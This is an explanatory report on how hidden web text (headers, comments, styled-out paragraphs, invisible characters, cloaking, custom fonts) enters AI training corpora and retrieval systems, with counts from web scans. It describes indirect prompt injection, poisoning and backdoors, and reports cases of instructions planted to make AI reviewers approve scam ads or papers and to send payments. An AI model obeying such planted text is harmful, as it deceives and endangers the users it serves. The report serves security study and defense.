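# Hidden Web Content in AI Training and Retrieval Data

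## How web pages become training and retrieval data

Hidden web content is text that a web server sends but that an ordinary reader of the page cannot see. It can sit in a part of the page that the browser does not display, in a comment that a programmer left in the code, in descriptive fields meant for search engines, or in a separate version of the page that only automated visitors receive. Much of it has an ordinary purpose, such as labeling parts of the page for screen readers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that software gathers from billions of web pages, and many chatbots also look up pages while they answer. In both cases, the software starts from the page's code, so anyone who can add a line to that code may be able to influence what a model learns or how it answers.

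### Source and rendered page

When a person opens a web page, the browser requests it from a server, which sends back a file written in HTML, the markup language of the web. This file, called the page's source, contains the words of the page mixed with tags that mark headings, links and images. The browser then applies style rules, which control size, colour, position and visibility, and runs scripts, small programs that can add or remove text. The text the person finally sees is called the rendered text.

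A page's source and its rendered text mostly overlap, but each can contain words that the other lacks. A style rule can keep a paragraph in the source from appearing on the screen. A script can add words that were never in the source, and a program that stores only the server's first reply misses them. Readers also see more than the machine does when a page carries programmatic advertisements, which automated systems place on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the main content of these advertisements does not appear in the plain text scraped from a page. With hidden content, the machine instead receives words that the reader does not see.

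Browsers offer two ways to read the text in part of a page, and Mozilla's *Node*, a reference page for developers, warns against confusing them. The property textContent returns the text of every element, including the code inside scripts and style sheets. The property innerText leaves out elements that the page's styles hide. Once the code is set aside, the difference between the two results is a rough first measure of the page's hidden content. It is rough because neither property returns comments in the source or can reveal cloaking, the practice of sending different pages to different visitors.

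### The training route

A crawler is a program that automatically fetches and stores web pages, largely by following links from pages it has already found. The best-documented crawler is CCBot, run by Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Common Crawl gives its archive away for free and adds a new crawl about once a month. CCBot follows robots.txt, a file in which site owners state which automated visitors may fetch which pages, and it prioritizes addresses near the well-linked core of the web. The resulting archive is a sample because, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally collects only part of a website. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages.

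Common Crawl's archive includes WARC and WET files, neither of which records how a page looked in a browser. According to Common Crawl, WARC files hold the raw server responses, with the technical headers and a record of the request. Any hidden text that the server sent to CCBot is therefore in the WARC file. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl extracted from the body of the HTML, without code or images. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 86.48 tebibytes of compressed WARC files and 5.85 tebibytes of WET files, about a fifteenth as much.

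The model's developer, a company or research institute, then turns the crawl into a training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns. The steps involved are called the curation pipeline, and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one in unusual detail, for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers started with 104 Common Crawl releases that ran to the end of 2024. They put the WARC files through a text extractor, software that turns HTML into plain text and usually drops menus and other boilerplate, and got 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules then removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long documents, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and long passages that recur across documents reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

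Small models called classifiers then sorted these documents into groups by topic and estimated quality, and the developers drew more heavily on the groups they judged better. The web part of the finished corpus contains text from 3.15 billion documents, about one in eighty of the original number. Software made nearly all of these decisions document by document, because no staff could read that much text.

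The last step is learning. The developer's software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the model's weights θ (the numbers that determine its output) so as to lower the quantity

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the token that in fact came next. The formula has no place for who wrote the text, or for whether a reader of the page could see it.

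According to Graf and colleagues, site owners determine who can write on a page, crawl operators and model developers determine what the crawler captures and the extractor keeps, and developers alone determine what the filters let through. They studied comments that readers can see, not hidden text, but control is divided the same way for both. Someone who plants text on a page has no direct control over any later step.

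### How far current corpora depend on Common Crawl

Open corpora depend almost entirely on Common Crawl, though the exact share depends on what is counted. Graf and colleagues state that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3, and all of DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open corpora. *Olmo 3* reports matching counts for Dolma 3, with 9.67 billion of 9.97 billion documents coming from Common Crawl. The developers then selected from this pool and gave academic papers and program code a larger share, so Common Crawl accounts for 76.1% of the tokens in the training mix. A further 2.56% comes from a set of mathematical pages reprocessed from Common Crawl, which brings its total share of the training tokens to about 79%.

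It is harder to judge how much commercial models rely on Common Crawl. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) call it the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets, and name GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM among the models that rely on it for web data. All three work for the Common Crawl Foundation, which has an interest in the claim. Still, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, also treats the archive as basic to the training of most language models, though it notes that the archive lacks pages behind a login and hence much of social media. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), who built a large corpus from Common Crawl at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describe its role similarly in *AICC*. Common Crawl attributes an often-repeated figure, that at least 64% of language models used its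 data, to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study. The figure is less useful now because the 47 models studied were published between 2019 and 2023.

None of this gives a share for the leading closed models of 2026, and outsiders cannot calculate one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that the developers of these models decide what to disclose about training data. They also run their own crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect possible training material, and specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists ClaudeBot as Anthropic's equivalent. These crawlers receive HTML from servers just as CCBot does, so they can also pick up hidden text. The developers do not disclose what they then keep, so findings from Common Crawl apply to their models only by analogy.

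### The retrieval route

A model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again, and they do not reliably record where a given fact came from. Many products therefore give the model text to consult. The product's operator, which may be a search company, a chatbot provider or a firm with its own collection, first crawls pages and extracts their text, much as for training. Software then splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and indexes them. The index may match words, or it may represent each passage as a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. The stored, searchable result is called a retrieval corpus.

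An indexed passage stays unused until someone asks a question to which it seems relevant. The system then searches the index, fetches the few passages that match best, and places them in the model's input next to the question. The model writes its answer from all of that input. A planted passage must therefore rank high enough to be fetched for a question that people actually ask, a requirement that does not exist in training.

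Training and retrieval can begin with the same copy of a page. OpenAI runs a second crawler, OAI-SearchBot, to gather pages for ChatGPT's search results, and lets site owners allow one crawler and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, visits a page live when a user's request calls for it, without drawing on a stored corpus. Because a user initiates the visit, the rules in robots.txt may not apply. Many experiments with hidden instructions test this kind of live reading, and their results may not hold for a retrieval corpus, where the text must first survive extraction and then rank high enough to appear in the search results.

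### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Data poisoning means placing text in a corpus to change the behaviour of a model that trains on the corpus or draws on it to answer questions. Graf and colleagues distinguish poisoning that aims to make the model pass on particular claims or recommendations to its users from poisoning that aims to damage the model, for instance by making it produce nonsense on certain subjects. A backdoor is a special case in which the behaviour learned from poisoned data appears only when a trigger phrase is present, so a tester who does not know the phrase has little chance of finding the fault.

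In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) locates these instructions in the data or tools the model uses to complete a user's query. The attacker never addresses the model directly, since the user's request brings the text in.

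In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems. One page it found contained a hidden line in its source telling AI assistants to change their conversational tone. The line was a prank, but because the page is in Common Crawl, the same line could in principle reach AI systems through both training data and retrieval.

When an assistant reads the page for a user, or a retrieval system fetches the passage, the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the page's text as one continuous sequence of tokens. Developers train the model to follow instructions but to distrust those that arrive in outside material. The model has to tell from the text which instructions came from outside, and it can get this wrong. According to Google, it may then silently follow the attacker's commands instead of doing what the user wanted. Any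 effect appears in the model's answer to that question.

In a training corpus, the same line is just more text to predict. There is no user or task, so the instruction has nothing to redirect. The line adds a few dozen terms to the sum L(θ), and training makes the model very slightly better at predicting that this kind of page contains this kind of sentence. A fifty-token sentence makes up less than one part in a hundred billion of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.93 trillion tokens.

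Training data can also be poisoned, but the poisoner has to write repeated examples of the desired claim or behaviour instead of a command. Graf and colleagues used short question-and-answer pairs that favour one company over a competitor. Successful poisoning would also last longer in training than in retrieval. The operator of a retrieval corpus can delete an offending page, whereas a learned behaviour is in the weights, reaches every user of the model, and may take retraining from scratch to remove. A passage fetched from a retrieval corpus can carry either an instruction or a falsehood that the model repeats. An experiment in which an assistant obeys a hidden line is not evidence about a model that has trained on that line, or vice versa.

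Hidden text undermines the most natural way to vet a web page for training or retrieval, which is to open it in a browser and read it. The browser shows the rendered text, but the crawler collected the HTML source.

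## How text is hidden from readers, and how often it is found

A web page passes through several stages between the server and the reader's screen, and its author can hide text at each one. The server can include text in its reply that browsers don't normally display. Style rules can hide words that would otherwise appear on the page. Some characters are invisible. Some servers also send machines a page that people never receive. Software that later processes the page may discard text hidden by one method but keep text hidden by another.

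### Text that browsers never display

Every reply from a web server begins with HTTP headers, which are short named fields that describe the file, such as its type and age. Site operators can add their own fields, and some now use names such as X-AI for messages to AI systems. Browsers process the headers but don't show them on the page. A crawler that keeps the full reply, as Common Crawl does in its WARC files, stores the headers too, but a program that works only from the HTML doesn't receive them.

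An HTML file can contain text that isn't displayed on the page. Programmers leave comments there for one another. Metadata, mostly in tags near the top of the file, describes the page to search engines and to the messaging services that build link previews. Structured data repeats facts such as a product's price in a format that search engines can parse, usually JSON-LD. Attributes attach text to single elements, such as a description of an image for people who cannot see it. A person sees only the normal page, while a program that takes in the raw HTML also receives the extra text.

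Some hidden text is visible to readers but easy to overlook. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) studied text planted to mislead AI systems that look for phishing sites. They note that a page's title is metadata that appears in the browser tab, but few people notice the end of a long one. They treat the web address as a hiding place for the same reason. They also include words in images. A person may overlook these words, and a program that reads only HTML does not receive them, but a model that examines screenshots can read them.

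### Text that styling conceals

A style rule can hide text that sits among the ordinary paragraphs of a page. The rule may tell the browser to leave an element out of the display, shrink it to a pixel, cut away the area where it would appear, make it transparent, move it beyond the edge of the window, or give the letters the colour of the background. Another element can also cover the text. The reader sees a blank space or no gap at all. A program that reads the page receives the hidden text as normal sentences, and it cannot tell them from the visible text around them unless it works out the effect of the style rules, which may be in a separate file.

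Koide and colleagues show that readers can make near-invisible words legible by selecting them with the mouse. They also describe text that needs no concealment because people ignore it, such as a small grey notice in a footer. Such a notice is rendered text, so it falls outside hidden content as defined here.

Scripts can also hide text. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam advertisement for military glasses whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Some hid the instruction with ordinary styling. Others stored it in encoded form, and a script decoded it and inserted it out of sight after the page had loaded. A crawler that does not run scripts would store only the encoded version, but an assistant using a real browser could receive the decoded instruction. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case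 of such an attack working against an advertisement checker in use.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters with no width. They have proper uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian or marking where a long word may break. On the military-glasses page, they appear between the letters of ordinary words. A person sees "Sale", but a machine receives the four letters with an invisible character between each pair, so a filter that searches for the word finds no match. The page also uses lookalikes from other alphabets in place of Latin letters.

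This trick hides the wording from security software, but people and machines still get the same message. A language model may recognize the words despite the extra characters, and Unit 42 says the author was counting on this. Because people can still read the text, the method tends to be combined with another that hides it from them. The extra characters also make hidden text harder to count, since researchers usually search for exact phrases.

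### Cloaking

A server can recognize many automated visitors by the name their software sends or by their network address, and serve them a different page from the one people see. This is called cloaking. Neither page has to contain a hidden element, so checking only one of them may reveal nothing wrong. Some site owners use cloaking to feed false pages to crawlers they do not want.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that an operator could also use cloaking to send instructions only to particular AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Searching Common Crawl's archive would not find these instructions.

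### A font that hides the harmful text from machines

LayerX, a browser-security company, built a page that gives machines harmless text and shows people something else, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A font file holds a drawing for each character, and the browser displays the drawing the font assigns. LayerX made a font that displayed an apparently random string as readable English. The rest of the stored text was video game fan fiction, which the page's styles hid by shrinking it to one pixel and matching its colour to the background. The person saw only the decoded string, in large green letters, which listed steps that would give an attacker control of the computer.

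In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe. None detected the danger, and in many cases the assistant encouraged the user to go ahead. Microsoft accepted LayerX's report. Google first gave it high priority, then closed it in January 2026, saying the attack relied too heavily on persuading the user. Several other companies declared it out of scope. Reports such as Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) brought the case to a wider public in March 2026.

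LayerX's claim that a font can "compromise every AI system" goes well beyond what this test showed. The assistants gave bad advice about a page they could not see properly, and LayerX limits the result to assistants that read HTML without fully rendering the page. A crawler that collected the page would store fan fiction and a meaningless string, neither of which would affect a model much. The case matters more for vetting, because someone who checked only the stored text would have approved the page.

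### A count of planted instructions

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count of hidden instructions on the open web. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched WARC files, which let them cover headers as well as HTML.

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases instead. They collected wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then created variants by replacing verbs and nouns with synonyms, which gave 3,963 phrases. An algorithm that searches for all of them in a single pass found 27,860 matches in the Common Crawl data.

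Many matches came from people writing about the subject in tutorials, news articles and documentation. So the researchers grouped matches that shared a phrase, a position and the surrounding text, and judged whether each group worked as an instruction to a machine or only quoted one. Two reviewers split the material, and the team cross-checked a random sample of 200 entries from each reviewer's share. They accepted every match in a header without further review, because no standard header would contain such a phrase. This rule is reasonable, but about half of the final collection depends on it.

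The reviewers confirmed that 12,075 of the matches in Common Crawl, or 43%, were instructions. The instructions appeared on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million.

To find more examples, the team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet's numeric addresses and so reach servers that no link leads to. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts. Censys alone supplied 1,700 of those hosts. Because the team searched these services for pages with suspicious phrases, the larger collection is useful for describing what planted instructions look like, but only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common they are.

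People copy most of these instructions. When the team grouped instructions with nearly the same wording, they got 363 templates, and 54 of those covered 95% of the collection. The most frequent, a request for random numbers, occurred 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, which asks for endless repetition of a fixed string, occurred 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. A header field called X-LLM occurred 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts. The figures for the repetition request and the header field are so close that they are probably counts of the same line, copied onto about a thousand servers, which would make up half of all the hosts in the study.

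Site operators themselves wrote 80.6% of the instructions in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers who post job advertisements, and 1.8% came from users who left comments or forum posts. The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million.

### Where the instructions were and who could see them

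Khodayari and colleagues recorded where each of the 15,387 instructions appeared in the server's reply. They treated headers, structured data, comments and metadata as invisible by nature. For instructions in the body of a page, they loaded the page in an automated Chrome browser in January 2026, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, and tested whether a person could see the text.

| Location | Instructions | Share of total |
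|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments | 675 | 4.4% |
| Metadata | 221 | 1.4% |
| Page body, concealed by styling | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| Page body, visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Page body, no longer found or page unreachable | 1,669 | 10.8% |

Of the instructions, 70% were in places that browsers never display, and styling hid enough others to bring the total to about 87%. Most of the remaining 13% had disappeared or could not be checked. Among instructions still present in the page body, styling hid 92%.

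In Common Crawl alone, 5,408 of the 12,075 instructions (45%) were in headers. The share is somewhat higher in the full collection because it includes data from Censys and Shodan. Most of the structured data was JSON-LD, which site owners write for search engines anyway.

Low contrast between letters and background was the most common way of hiding text in the page body, with 2,397 cases. Another element covered the text in 1,860 cases, and the text was outside the visible part of the window in 1,802. Tiny letters accounted for 1,358 cases and pixel-sized elements for 851. Only 281 cases used the simplest method, a rule that tells the browser not to show the element. Clipping accounted for 108 cases, while transparency, layer order and placement far off-screen each had fewer than 30. The counts overlap because a hidden instruction met about three of these conditions on average.

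Some of these tests can count text as hidden even though people could read it. The researchers counted text as concealed when its contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. This would include a pale grey line that most people could read with some effort. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which may include lines that a reader could reach by scrolling. These doubts apply only to the 2,703 instructions in the page body, not to the 70% in headers, comments and similar places.

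### How long the instructions had been there

The same team looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated snapshots of websites, and found usable copies for about nine pages in ten. Of the archived pages, 93.1% already carried a planted instruction three months before the October 2025 crawl, 77.3% six months before, and 65.8% twelve months before. A page that stays unchanged for a year can enter about a dozen of Common Crawl's monthly releases.

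These figures can't be used to estimate how long a newly planted instruction is likely to last, because the sample overrepresents long-lived ones. The team started from pages that still had an instruction in October 2025 and looked backwards, so they missed any that an owner had planted and removed before then. The visibility check gives a rough idea of how many instructions disappear over time. By January 2026, about three months later, 34% of the instructions in page bodies were no longer there. That group leaves out headers and includes job advertisements and forms, which site owners change often. Some pages may also have shown the automated browser different content, though the researchers tried to rule this out by reloading pages in a normal browser and checking by hand.

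### What the count leaves out

Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound, meaning that the true number is probably higher, but they do not estimate how many cases they missed. The search relied on known English phrases, so it could miss other languages, new wordings, and words broken up by invisible characters. It covered only text, not words inside images. It also could not find instructions on pages missing from Common Crawl, such as those behind a login, or instructions that a server sends only to visitors other than Common Crawl's crawler.

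A larger gap is that each of the 3,963 phrases belongs to a command addressed to a machine. A hidden paragraph that praises a product or repeats a false claim about a competitor contains no such command, so it would not match. But someone poisoning training data needs repeated claims rather than commands. The count therefore measures hidden text aimed at assistants that read pages, and does not estimate the amount of hidden text written to shape what a model learns.

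### Other scans of the open web

Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way. According to *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google staff first matched common phrases, then used the company's Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it was out of place in its document, and finally reviewed the results by hand. They too found that most matches were educational material. They repeated the scan on several crawls and found that malicious cases rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026.

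The 32% increase is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the number of malicious cases at either date, and a rise of that size means little if the starting number was small. Google also does not mention in the post whether it adjusted for differences between crawls, each of which covers a different sample of two to three billion pages. It describes the malicious cases as unsophisticated and mostly the work of individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks, but expects them to grow in scale and sophistication.

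On 22 April 2026, a day before Google's post, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live websites. Four were hidden in HTML comments, four by styling and one in metadata, while one was in plain view. Their apparent aims included sending 5,000 dollars through PayPal, deleting files and stealing a secret key. The report shows that such pages exist, but not that any AI system obeyed one. One of the most alarming cases may be a puzzle from a security contest, since it tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden token that players look for in such contests.

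Sewani takes wording reused across several sites as a sign of organized tools. Help Net Security, in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues observed far more reuse than Sewani did but saw no proof of coordination. The phrases are short and well known, so site owners may be copying them from one another.

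### Why people plant instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instructions by purpose, giving some more than one label. The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt the AI, usually by asking for nonsense or endless output. The next largest, with 4,093, was meant to protect personal data or copyright, for instance by forbidding the use of a page for training. A third group, with 3,096, was meant to detect bots. For example, an employer may add an instruction to a job application form for any AI to include a certain word, in order to spot automated applicants. Promotion was the purpose of 1,521 instructions, and 13 were attempts to extract secrets. The purpose of 2,632 was unclear.

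The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two often appear on the same host. Of 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. Since operators wrote most of these lines on their own sites, much of the disruption looks like an attempt to spoil the data for companies that copy pages without permission. These operators have few other defenses, because robots.txt works only if a crawler respects it. However, the disruption can also harm other people, such as a reader who asks an assistant for a summary and gets random numbers.

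Security companies tend to describe the same behaviour as an attack. One of Sewani's cases is a hidden notice that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, with a request for a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes it as denial of service. Google puts attempts to deter AI agents in a separate category, though it regards some methods as more insidious, such as luring an agent to a page of text that never finishes loading.

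Hidden text that promotes something is closer to ordinary deception, because its author wants the machine to present a biased judgment as its own. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 instructions to favour a job candidate. Google found one text that seemed to come from an automated tool for improving search rankings.

Instructions to AI reviewers have also been hidden in scientific papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 such papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. The instructions were often in white or microscopic letters, and they targeted reviewers who passed the manuscript to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reproduces the wording. Ten of the instructions demanded a positive review, and three told the model to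 recommend acceptance. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also reports that such instructions have raised ratings in controlled studies.

Other hidden instructions are jokes or attempts to help. Khodayari and colleagues collected one instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and considered these requests benign. Unit 42's own article opens with a directive for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

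### Hidden text with an ordinary purpose

Most web designers who hide text do so for reasons unrelated to AI. A drop-down menu is in the HTML before anyone opens it, as are the answers in a collapsed list of questions, the second tab of a product description and the error message of a form. Designers also write hidden labels for screen readers, programs that read pages aloud to blind people. For example, a button may show only a magnifying glass but have a hidden label containing the word "Search". A screen reader speaks that word, and a crawler receives it as text.

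Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Sewani all searched for instructions, so their studies do not show what share of hidden text is ordinary. If even one in a hundred pages in Common Crawl had a collapsed menu or a concealed label, such pages would outnumber those with confirmed instructions by more than a thousand to one. A filter that rejected every page with hidden text would discard mostly harmless material and penalize sites that use hidden text to help blind readers.

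It is often impossible to tell from the technique alone whether text was hidden for design reasons or to plant instructions, because people who plant instructions use the same tools as designers. In one of Sewani's cases, the author hid a sentence with "visually-hidden", a standard style class that takes text off the screen but leaves it available to screen readers. The same element had an attribute that tells screen readers to skip it, which designers sometimes use for decoration that would be tedious to hear. Together, the class and the attribute hid the sentence from both sighted and blind visitors, but a program reading the HTML would still receive it.

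## What crawlers and text extractors keep

Hidden text enters a corpus only if a crawler stores it and a text extractor keeps it. Most crawlers store whatever the server sends. Extractors are designed to remove menus, advertisements and other boilerplate, so they may keep a hidden sentence that reads like part of an article. Whether they do depends largely on where the sentence is in the file.

### Static and rendered crawls

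Crawlers fetch pages in one of two ways. In a static fetch, which Common Crawl uses, the crawler requests an address and saves the HTML that comes back, without running any scripts. In a rendered fetch, the crawler loads the page in a real browser, which also downloads the style files, images and scripts that the HTML refers to, runs the scripts, and works out the size, colour and position of every element. The crawler can then save the resulting page or take a screenshot. Khodayari and colleagues used a rendered fetch to check whether the instructions they had found were visible to people. Rendering takes many more requests and much more computing time per page, which is a serious obstacle for an archive that collects two billion pages in a single crawl.

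A static copy of a page often lacks the information needed to tell that text is hidden. For example, a paragraph's tag may carry only the class name "note", while the rule that turns "note" paragraphs white or moves them off the screen is in a separate style file. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Dripper* that Common Crawl typically stores raw HTML without the style sheets that rendering requires, so anyone working from the archive has the class name but not the rule. Downloading the style file later may not help, because the site may have changed or deleted it. Even with the rule, white text is hidden only if the background is white, and the background may come from another rule or an image.

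Scripts cause a similar problem. A script can hide a paragraph just after the page loads, or reveal one when the reader clicks on a question. The static copy shows the page before either change, so a hidden paragraph may look visible in it and a readable one may look hidden.

An extractor can sometimes detect hidden text by inspecting the HTML tags, without rendering the page. The "hidden" attribute in an element's tag is an instruction to the browser not to display that element. The rule display:none has the same effect when it is written inside the tag as an inline style.

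Rendering a page makes it easier to test whether text is visible, but it does not remove hidden text. If the crawler saves the HTML after the scripts have run, the hidden paragraphs are still in it. The innerText property would omit a paragraph with display:none but would still return white text on a white background, because the browser lays it out like any other text. Rendering can also add hidden text, as on the military-glasses page, where a script decoded some of the instructions.

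### From tag stripping to main-content extraction

The simplest extractor removes HTML tags, scripts and style sheets and keeps all the remaining words. Common Crawl's WET files are close to this. They include menus, footers and cookie notices along with the article, so developers of newer corpora mostly start from the WARC files instead and use an extractor that tries to find the main content. One reason, according to Ma and colleagues, is a result from DCLM's developers: two such extractors, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, improved a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by at least 2.5 points compared with WET files.

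*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists the source of the text in the largest open corpora, and Ma and colleagues add their own corpus, AICC.

| Corpus | Year | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2020 | WET files |
| RedPajama | 2023 | WET files |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Trafilatura |
| Dolma | 2024 | WET files or Resiliparse (accounts differ) |
| FineWeb | 2024 | Trafilatura |
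| DCLM | 2024 | Resiliparse |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | jusText |
| AICC | 2025 | MinerU-HTML |

Li and colleagues list Dolma as using WET files, while Ma and colleagues list it as using Resiliparse, perhaps because they are describing different releases. Every corpus in the table except AICC dates from before 2025, so the table mostly shows past practice. However, a developer who trains on FineWeb or DCLM today still inherits the extraction decisions made in 2024.

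According to Li and colleagues, developers chose among these tools by inspecting samples and comparing speed, the amount of text left after filtering, and the scores of the resulting models. The DCLM team preferred Resiliparse because it was fast. The Nemotron-CC team preferred jusText because more text passed their quality filter. None of these reasons concerns hidden text, so any protection the tools provide against it is incidental.

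### Extractors that follow rules

jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each as main content or boilerplate. Li and colleagues name three features that it uses: the length of the block, the density of links in it, and the frequency of stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "of". A menu is short, full of links and poor in stopwords, so jusText drops it. Tables and program code also contain few stopwords, and jusText often drops them too. None of the three features depends on whether a person can see the block. A hidden paragraph of ordinary prose should therefore pass, while a hidden list of keywords probably would not.

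Resiliparse has two modes. Its manual, *HTML2Text*, describes the default output as all the "visible text" in the body of the page, but this mode only skips scripts, style sheets and a few other kinds of element that browsers generally do not show. It does not apply style rules. The main-content mode, which the DCLM team used, also removes navigation, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and, as far as it can detect them without rendering, invisible elements.

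The sample page in the manual contains a link with the attribute aria-hidden, which makes screen readers skip it. The default mode keeps the link's text, and the main-content mode drops it. This confirms that the main-content mode checks attributes. However, aria-hidden does not hide text from sighted readers, so the tool removed words that most people could have read.

It is less clear whether Resiliparse keeps alt text, the written description of an image. In the manual, alt text extraction is on by default, and alt text appears in the sample output of both modes. In the API reference, a list of the tool's settings, it is off by default. The default may have changed between versions, since Li and colleagues describe the tool as C++ code and the current package is written in Rust. Developers can also override the default. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*, a reference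 page for the company's data-preparation software, shows main-content mode switched on and alt text switched off. Two corpora built with Resiliparse may therefore differ in whether they contain alt text.

Trafilatura first deletes elements that match a list of unwanted patterns. It then deletes images, along with their alt text, unless the user has asked for images. Finally, it removes blocks that consist mostly of links.

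The evidence that Trafilatura's list of patterns covers hidden elements is indirect, and comes from the documentation for two Rust rewrites of the tool. Docs.rs' *trafilatura 0.3.0* lists hidden elements among those removed during cleaning. Docs.rs' *Crate kawat_xpath* describes the original tool's patterns as simple tests on attributes and strings. If both descriptions are right, Trafilatura should catch the "hidden" attribute and an inline display:none but miss a paragraph that a separate stylesheet turns white.

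Trafilatura can also fall back on other methods, including jusText, when its own rules find too little text. These methods may apply different tests, so they could conceivably restore text that Trafilatura's own rules exclude. The last resort is a simple routine that, according to Trafilatura's *Core functions*, looks for paragraphs or for metadata in JSON, the format most structured data uses. If the other methods fail, structured data that no reader sees could become the extracted text.

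Both tools have a "comments" setting that controls whether the output includes the remarks readers post below an article. The setting does not affect the comments that programmers leave in HTML, which Resiliparse always skips, according to its API reference.

Software can account for more styling without running a browser. Docs.rs' *html2text 0.17.1* describes a converter that reads style rules inside the HTML file and removes elements with display:none and some with no height. It can also record text and background colours, which a later program could compare. The converter is a general-purpose tool that the developers of the corpora above did not use, and style rules in a separate file would still be a problem for anyone working from Common Crawl.

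### Extractors that use a language model

Rules based on length and links fail on many layouts, so some developers have trained small language models to find the main content. Dripper and MinerU-HTML, two closely related systems from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, use a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The software divides the page into blocks and prepares a simplified copy, in which the model labels each block "main" or "other". The software then assembles the output from the "main" blocks, so the model cannot add invented text to it.

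Liu and colleagues measured how well tools extract the main content of web pages, using 7,809 pages on which people had marked that content. They scored the tools by F1, which is high only when a tool keeps most of the main content and little else. Dripper scored 0.878, compared with 0.640 for Trafilatura and 0.629 for Resiliparse.

Dripper's design suggests that it may still be worse at removing hidden text. To shorten the input, the software deletes every attribute except class and id, which hold names that designers give to elements. This step and others cut the average page from 44,590 tokens to 6,960. The deleted attributes include "hidden" and all inline styles, which Resiliparse's main-content mode can use to detect hidden text. A hidden paragraph therefore looks like any other to Dripper's model, unless a class name such as "visually-hidden" identifies it. The labels used to train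 Dripper have the same weakness, because Liu and colleagues obtained them from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also given the simplified pages.

Even a small model is too expensive to run on every page of a crawl as large as Common Crawl. Ma and colleagues therefore group the pages of a site that share a template. The model labels one page from each group, and the software turns those labels into rules for the other pages. The researchers estimate that Common Crawl's 300 billion documents form about 1.2 billion groups, so the model would need to process only 0.4% of the pages. The software also shortens long blocks before passing them to the model, cutting some paragraphs to their first 200 characters, but the output contains the full paragraphs.

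This arrangement works well for boilerplate, which is usually in the same place on every page of a site, but it is poor at catching an odd sentence on one page. If the rule for a group is to keep a certain column, everything in that column goes into AICC, whether or not a browser would display it. This matters in practice because AICC contains 7.3 trillion tokens from two Common Crawl snapshots, although Ma and colleagues do not report how much of that text is hidden.

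### A page with six hidden strings

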